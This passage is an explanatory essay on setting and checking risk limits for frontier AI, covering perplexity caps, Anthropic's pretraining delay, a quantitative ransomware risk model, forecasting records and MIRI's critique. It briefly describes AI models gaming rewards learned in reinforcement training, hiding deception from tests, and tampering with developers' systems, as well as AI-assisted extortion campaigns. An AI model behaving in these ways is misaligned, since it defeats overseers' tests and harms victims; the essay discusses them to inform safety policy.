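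### Proposals for explicit limits

Koessler and colleagues want companies to state risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, as in the biological weapon example. They would still have companies base day-to-day decisions mainly on capabilities, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They suggest that a risk estimate could also inform a decision directly, but should not settle it.

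One argument for a stated risk limit is that it makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing the result. Another is that it lets the company spend its safety budget consistently without tying it to particular safeguards that may soon be out of date. But a strict limit rewards whoever produces the lowest risk estimate, and a general-purpose system has so many good and bad uses that adding up its risks and benefits is very hard. The recommendation to derive capability thresholds from risk estimates is a sensible response to both sets of arguments, though poor estimates will produce poor thresholds even if the capability test is precise.

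The paper also lists three value judgements that someone has to make: how to weigh harm against benefit, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide, but encourage companies to experiment in the meantime.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* (2025), from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, focuses on how to set these thresholds. It recommends wide safety margins, comparison with a suitable baseline, and deliberation that includes people outside the companies. It also recommends that developers be responsible for showing that their models are safe, rather than leaving others to show that they are dangerous.

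Other proposals borrow from older industries. A framework by Campos and colleagues (2025), cited by Ziosi and colleagues, adapts risk management from nuclear power and aviation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared AI with nuclear plants and suggested that the chance of it causing human extinction should be no more than about 1 in 100 million a year.

Risk limits borrowed from other industries need care because they depend on what is being counted. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. If a million copies of an AI system ran continuously under the same hourly limit, they would accumulate a billion hours in 1,000 hours, so the limit would allow a catastrophe about every six weeks. Each hour that a widely used AI system runs might also contribute to harm anywhere, whereas an hour of flight puts one aircraft at risk.

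Britain treats a 1 in a million annual chance of death as a "broadly acceptable" level of nuclear risk. Applied to 8 billion people, that level would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a pandemic that killed 8 million people would meet the limit, because each person's risk would be 1 in a million. Few people would call that pandemic risk acceptable. The American reactor goals have the same weakness.

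### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out their position, argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Setting such limits does not require an estimate of harm. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies would agree on these limits together and need safeguards in place before each step up.

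A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most of an AI system's intelligence comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and that developers should compare their progress by how well their models predict text.

A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. The evaluator takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and reverses the sign. The average of these values over the passage is the model's loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

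The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) says that OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%, which looks modest considering how much more the models could do.

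Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to go below an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a concrete milestone. One attraction of such a limit is that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many tests have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Another is that a limit on loss takes account of better algorithms, which a limit on computing power misses.

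### Kaplan's reply and other objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss alone as a limit. After pretraining, developers train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers, and the loss does not measure what the models gain from this training. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 had about the same loss, according to The Rupture Brief, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. Lorica gives a score of 149 for o3, another model with a similar loss.

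Kaplan worries mainly that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model trained with rewards may learn to get them in ways its developers did not want. In that case, the limit would slow progress and make the resulting models harder to trust.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue despite the limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the largest companies' models behaved the same way, a year under a fixed limit would still bring about six months' worth of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially since companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if they could not improve pretraining.

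OpenAI's history suggests the effect could be larger or smaller than this, depending on the period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the gains came from training done after pretraining. A limit at GPT-4's level would hardly have slowed OpenAI during those years. Pretraining then improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so a limit would have more effect now.

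Comparing companies is also difficult, because each measures its loss on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. The company that divides the passage into 100 tokens reports an average loss of 0.90 per token, and the one that divides it into 120 reports 0.75. Measuring the loss per character would correct for the difference in tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily prepare a set of text for all companies to use.

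They worry more about cheating. They imagine a company that trains a model never to produce the letter Z. The model gives a probability of zero to any token with a Z in it, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one. It would seem extremely weak, even though it could be very capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one. A company could also raise a model's perplexity by changing its training methods for legitimate reasons.

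Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep discovering better methods while the limit is in force. If the limit ended, or if a company broke it, companies no longer following it could use all of those methods at once and catch up quickly. They still support the proposal, mainly because it would establish a shared standard that people could improve. However, they prefer other ways of slowing down and want an independent body to judge compliance.

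Perplexity is less directly connected to harm than any other measure in use. In the biological weapon example, an analyst could at least argue about how an exam score affected an attacker's chances, but nobody has a similar model of how a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would affect them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A perplexity limit therefore gives people time to find out what models can do, but it would be a mistake to treat any particular value as safe.

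### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he said that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its own best models in September.

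*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait.

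Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, used a model to estimate what these steps would achieve. Lifland (2026) gives the median results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
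| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

The six-week delay has little effect in the model because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new AI model. Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low and says the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. The estimates also measure only time. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect the AI model from theft and improve its alignment, and six weeks of work on those problems could have value that the estimates don't count.

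Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how safe AI can become and how soon. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. They disagree partly about facts, such as how hard it is to align a very capable system. But "very small" could mean 1 in 100 to one of them and 1 in a million to the other, and they would then want different policies even if they agreed on every estimate.

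## Can a risk limit for frontier AI be estimated and checked?

No frontier AI company has had to show that its models keep the chance of a disaster below a stated number. Supporters of such a limit argue that somebody already decides how much risk to take, that a stated limit would make that decision public, and that even a rough estimate of the risk can guide it.

### The argument for a stated limit

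A company that releases a model has decided to accept whatever risk the model adds. Koessler and colleagues use this point to answer the objection that people will never agree on the value of a life or on how cautious to be. Companies already settle those questions implicitly, so the difficulty of agreeing is a reason to start the discussion early.

At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held a session on thresholds with participants from AI companies and the nuclear and aviation industries. The participants warned that a numerical limit can hide the value judgements behind it, according to the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit*. Existing limits support the warning. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Some of that gap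 may come from what each limit covers, but a reader who sees only the number cannot tell how much. A regulator would therefore have to publish its reasons along with the limit.

It is less clear whether a rough estimate can guide the decision. Participants at the Paris session noted that it would be hard to set limits like those in nuclear power and aviation for frontier AI. Its risks are difficult to estimate because the systems are new and keep changing, there is little data on past incidents, and people use them for almost everything. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. It was new when Farmer proposed his curve in 1967, but American regulators did not adopt their goals until 1986. Reactor engineers also had failure records for pumps and valves, and an AI model has no comparable parts.

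Ziosi and colleagues add that a single score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. They also doubt that anyone knows how to combine unlike harms, such as deaths from a weapon, money lost to fraud, and discrimination. Some industries let one risk rise if another falls by at least as much. Under that rule, an AI company could offset a greater risk of biological attack by reducing fraud. There is also no agreement on whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable.

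These are good reasons not to set one limit for everything a model might do. They are weaker reasons against a limit on one kind of harm that has a natural unit of measurement and many past cases. Cybercrime is the best candidate, because attacks are common and most of the damage is financial.

### A ransomware model, step by step

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. The one it describes most fully is a ransomware attack, in which a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in an internet-connected system. The group copies the company's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money both to unlock them and to keep the copies private.

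The expected damage per year is the product of four factors: the number of groups, the number of attacks each attempts, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from each success. Murray and colleagues first estimated these factors for a world in which criminals get no useful help from AI:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of completing nine steps. For example, the attackers have a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of then running their own software, and a 70% chance of gaining an administrator's powers. The damage is about $650,000 to restore the company's systems, plus an average of $165,000 in ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay.

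The number of groups is much less certain. Murray and colleagues guessed that 700 criminal teams rent ransomware from its developers. They assumed that about 200 of these were the right size and that 40% of those attacked companies of this kind. Of those 80 groups, they assumed that 40% both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about nine, which they rounded to ten. They had three estimates for the number of attempts (150, 350 and 400) and settled on 200.

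They also gave a low and a high value for each input, meant to leave a 5% chance that the true value is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The table shows how the $102 million changes when one input changes and the others stay at their best estimates.

| Input | Low | Best estimate | High | Annual damage, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 | $10m to $410m |
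| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | $38m to $256m |
| Chance of getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% | $43m to $154m |
| Chance of running malicious software | 20% | 50% | 90% | $41m to $184m |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.35m | $0.8m | $1.9m | $45m to $243m |

Suppose a regulator allows AI to add no more than $100 million a year to the damage from these attacks, and AI raises each of the four factors by a quarter. Because the factors multiply, damage rises to 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, times its original level, which adds $148 million and exceeds the limit. If there is only one such group, AI adds $15 million, well within the limit. If there are 40, it adds $590 million. AI helps the attackers equally in all three cases, and only the guess about the number of groups differs.

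A limit on the proportional increase would avoid this problem, since damage rises 2.4 times in every case. But Koessler and colleagues point out that the same percentage increase adds many more deaths when the cause is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks, so setting a limit that reflects actual harm requires an estimate of the baseline.

The baseline passes one rough check. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much per person as these groups, ransom payments worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put the total for 2024 at $813 million. This supports the general scale of the ransom figures, but the check does not cover recovery costs, which make up about four-fifths of the damage in the model.

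### Asking experts what AI would change

To connect AI test scores to crime, Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks from two hacking test sets, Cybench and BountyBench, by difficulty. They then asked nine cybersecurity experts to suppose that criminals had an AI system able to solve every task up to a certain level, and to estimate how each factor in the ransomware model would change. With ten factors and five levels, every expert gave 50 best guesses, each with a range. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them.

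The experts gave fairly similar estimates of the chance of completing each step. They disagreed much more about the number of groups and the damage per attack, and the disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a figure a third as large. The tests also fit some factors poorly. Neither test measures skill at negotiating a ransom, so the study used Cybench for that factor, partly because it includes tasks on cryptography.

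Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts and recruited nine, who had time for only one of the study's nine risk models, the one for ransomware. For the other eight, they used a language model playing five invented experts. These simulated experts also answered the ransomware questions, and their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts' estimates. The resulting estimates of how much AI increased total damage sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

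In seven of the nine models, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage. It decreased the expected damage in the other two, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They publish them so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is harder when a company says only that an AI model provides "significant" help.

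Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, also want numerical thresholds despite the uncertainty, so that people can tell when they are getting close to one. Like Murray and colleagues, they recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which each link has a probability. When new evidence changes one probability, analysts can recalculate the rest. This makes a model easier to correct, but someone still has to supply the initial probabilities.

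### How well forecasters have done

Nobody can yet score a forecast of an AI catastrophe, but the outcomes of some related forecasts are now known. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, about the future of AI. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. On average, the superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025.

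The institute also asked biosecurity experts about the annual chance of a human-caused pandemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but when researchers ran the test in 2025, an existing model had already reached it. Nobody knows whether the experts were right that this ability makes such a pandemic five times as likely, and a risk limit depends on that kind of judgement.

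NASA's working engineers made a useful estimate of a rare disaster, the loss of a space shuttle. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that they put the chance at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers, who had a schedule to keep, put it at 1 in 100,000. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

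AI companies would face a similar temptation if a low estimate let them release a model. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate each step towards a harm. One person might judge whether AI helps an attacker plan a biological weapon, and another whether it helps to release one, so nobody could easily manipulate the overall estimate.

### Where the comparison with older technologies fails

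Unlike a failing pump, an attacker can choose the worst moment to strike, which is partly why the NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals for reactors. A limit on AI misuse that ignored attackers would leave out the main risk. Suppose that testers send a model a million harmful requests, worded at random, and it refuses them all. By the rule of three, it would comply with fewer than about 3 in a million requests of that kind. But an attacker can try thousands of wordings until one works and then post it online. Every copy of the model has the same weakness, so that wording may succeed almost every time for anyone who uses it.

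Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that five older industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) all combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against certain failures, such as aviation's rule that no single failure may destroy an aircraft. AI developers can offer few such guarantees, because training automatically sets billions of numbers inside a model and nobody can fully explain what those numbers do. Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI systems that developers could prove safe.

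Airliners also change more slowly than frontier AI models, so old accident records remain useful. In May 2024 a leading model solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, and by October 2025 the best result that Murray and colleagues used was 55%. An expert panel can take months to produce estimates, and by then the estimates may describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

There is no agreed baseline for marginal risk either, and competition makes this worse. A company could count models it expects competitors to release soon as part of the baseline. If five companies are about to release equally dangerous models, each could then argue that its own adds almost no risk, because the other four will be available anyway. Koessler and colleagues warn that this reasoning could lead every company to behave recklessly.

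Finally, a model could do great damage before its release if someone stole it or if it tampered with its developer's systems. Companies often use their most capable systems internally first, to write code or do research. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know much less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on releases, and that some researchers suspect there may be no proper process. A limit that applies only at release would not cover harm done before then, so a regulator would need to set another for training and internal use.

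### A reliability engineer's objection

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the risk is already far higher than ordinary engineering practice would accept. Its author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, writes that a well-run refinery accepts at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from any single source. MIRI favours an international halt to developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

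The essay uses a 5% to 10% chance of human extinction from AI, a figure taken from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. It compares this with a standard attributed to the physicist Arthur Compton. During the Second World War, some scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton reportedly decided to leave the project if the chance was above 3 in a million. The survey's lower figure is about 17,000 times that limit.

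The two numbers are very different kinds of evidence, because physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, while the survey collected opinions about a technology that did not exist. The essay acknowledges that the survey's figure covers the whole field over an unstated period, not one project in one year. Its point would hold with a much lower figure, since even 0.05% is well over a hundred times Compton's limit. But by the author's own guesses, a halt would not meet that limit either. An international ban would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and heavy investment in alignment would cut it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, that leaves a risk between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000.

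The essay's distinction between evident and hidden failures is more useful for setting limits. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not discover that the spare is flat until they need it. Training a model to pass tests for deception may make it more honest, or it may make it better at hiding deception from the tests. The test results would look the same either way, but the second outcome turns an evident failure into a hidden one.

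The essay also criticizes major AI companies because none has published a numerical estimate of the risk that remains after its safeguards. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a companion piece from MIRI, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five company frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found no process for producing such an estimate. They argue that a company should quantify its uncertainty, even if it has to guess, and include dangers nobody has thought of. They also point out that a test shows only the minimum a model can do, since users may later find ways to make it do more.

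A company's guess about unknown dangers could easily outweigh all the risks it has measured. If the known risks add up to 1 in 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that the company has missed a danger of 1 in 100, the total is about 11 in 10,000. Outsiders would have no way to check this guess, even though it accounts for most of the total. Publishing the guess would still be useful, because a company that called the total negligible would have to explain why it thought its list of dangers was nearly complete.

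Companies have some relevant experience because each new model partly resembles earlier ones that many millions of people have used. If a safeguard has repeatedly failed on older models, that is good evidence that it may fail on the next. Past success is weaker evidence that a safeguard will work, especially if the new model can do something that no earlier model could. It is weakest for the hidden failures that worry MIRI most, because testing a model that could not deceive its testers provides little evidence about one that can.

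### What AI-assisted attacks already show

Cybercrime now provides evidence from the actual use of AI. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. In the ransomware model's baseline, a group of ten people succeeds about 13 times a year. The comparison is loose, because the real attacker did not have to encrypt anything and Anthropic reported the case because it was striking. But it suggests that a model based on older crime can go out of date quickly. By November 2025, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI to do 80% to 90% of the work in a spying campaign.

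A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. They used existing methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. The agency said that good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen.

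This gives a first, rough test of the predictions. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main reason for the increase in risk in any of the nine models. The simulated experts had reasoned that fear of the police and lack of equipment would hold criminals back. Faster and more persistent attacks suggest that the experts underestimated the number of attempts as a factor, although the agency did not measure each factor separately.

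Records of software flaws are harder to interpret. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but that is now about 1,400 flaws, up from fewer than 700 the year before, and they have had little time to use the newest ones. But software becomes safer when defenders find and fix flaws, so the total number recorded is a poor measure of harm.

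Even good records of total damage would not show whether a particular company had kept to its limit, because attackers switch between models and victims rarely know which one was used. The records are also little help in judging the risks from biological weapons or loss of control, where there may be no small failures to learn from before a very large one.

### What to do while the estimates are poor

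Who has the burden of proof may matter more than the exact limit. In the ransomware example, AI added between $15 million and $590 million a year, and the limit was $100 million. Because that range includes the limit, the regulator cannot prove that the model breaks it, and the company cannot prove that the model meets it. The company can therefore release the model if the burden is on the regulator, but not if the burden is on the company. Putting the burden on developers gives them a reason to gather better evidence, but where nobody can gather it, the rule amounts to a ban.

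Developers could try to meet that burden with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ziosi and colleagues question whether this method suits a technology that changes so quickly, because a well-organised argument about known dangers can create false confidence about unknown ones. Touzet and colleagues do not think a safety case can replace a risk model, because it is meant to defend a conclusion, not to estimate how likely each harm is. They suggest that developers build risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This would at least separate the people who estimate the risk from those who decide how much is acceptable.

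Releasing a model in stages can reveal common problems before they affect many people, but it is a weak test for deliberate misuse. If 1 user in 100,000 wants to cause serious harm, a trial with 10,000 users will probably include none of them. Companies also tend to choose early users they trust, which makes including one even less likely. A staged release cannot be reversed if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because people can keep the copies they have downloaded.

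Incident reporting helps with several of these problems and can begin before anyone agrees on a limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting near misses and small harms as well as disasters. Nuclear regulators used near misses to learn about accidents too rare to count. For AI, reports could show how often safeguards fail and whether attackers then do any damage. They should also cover internal use, which outsiders cannot observe.

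Halting development avoids the need for a precise estimate, because people may consider even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction too high. But it also gives up the benefits of better models and the experience of using them. Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone creates superintelligence with today's understanding. If they are right, that experience would come too late. The case for a halt is therefore strongest for systems that people could not correct after a failure, and much weaker for a model that only makes ordinary fraud somewhat cheaper.

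In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put more effort into helping society withstand harm. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, a view close to Wildavsky's. The British agency's finding supports them, at least for the attacks seen so far.

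The ransomware model also shows the value of resilience. With AI raising every factor by a quarter, the damage came to about $250 million a year. If companies fixed security flaws faster and cut the attackers' chance of getting in by about 58%, as in a fall from 60% to 25%, the damage would drop to about $104 million, almost what it was without AI. This would work whichever AI system the criminals used, and without anyone needing to know how many criminals there were. But thousands of small companies would need time to improve their security, and attackers may adopt new tools sooner. Resilience also depends on people surviving the first failure and being able to recover from it, which MIRI does not expect with superintelligence.
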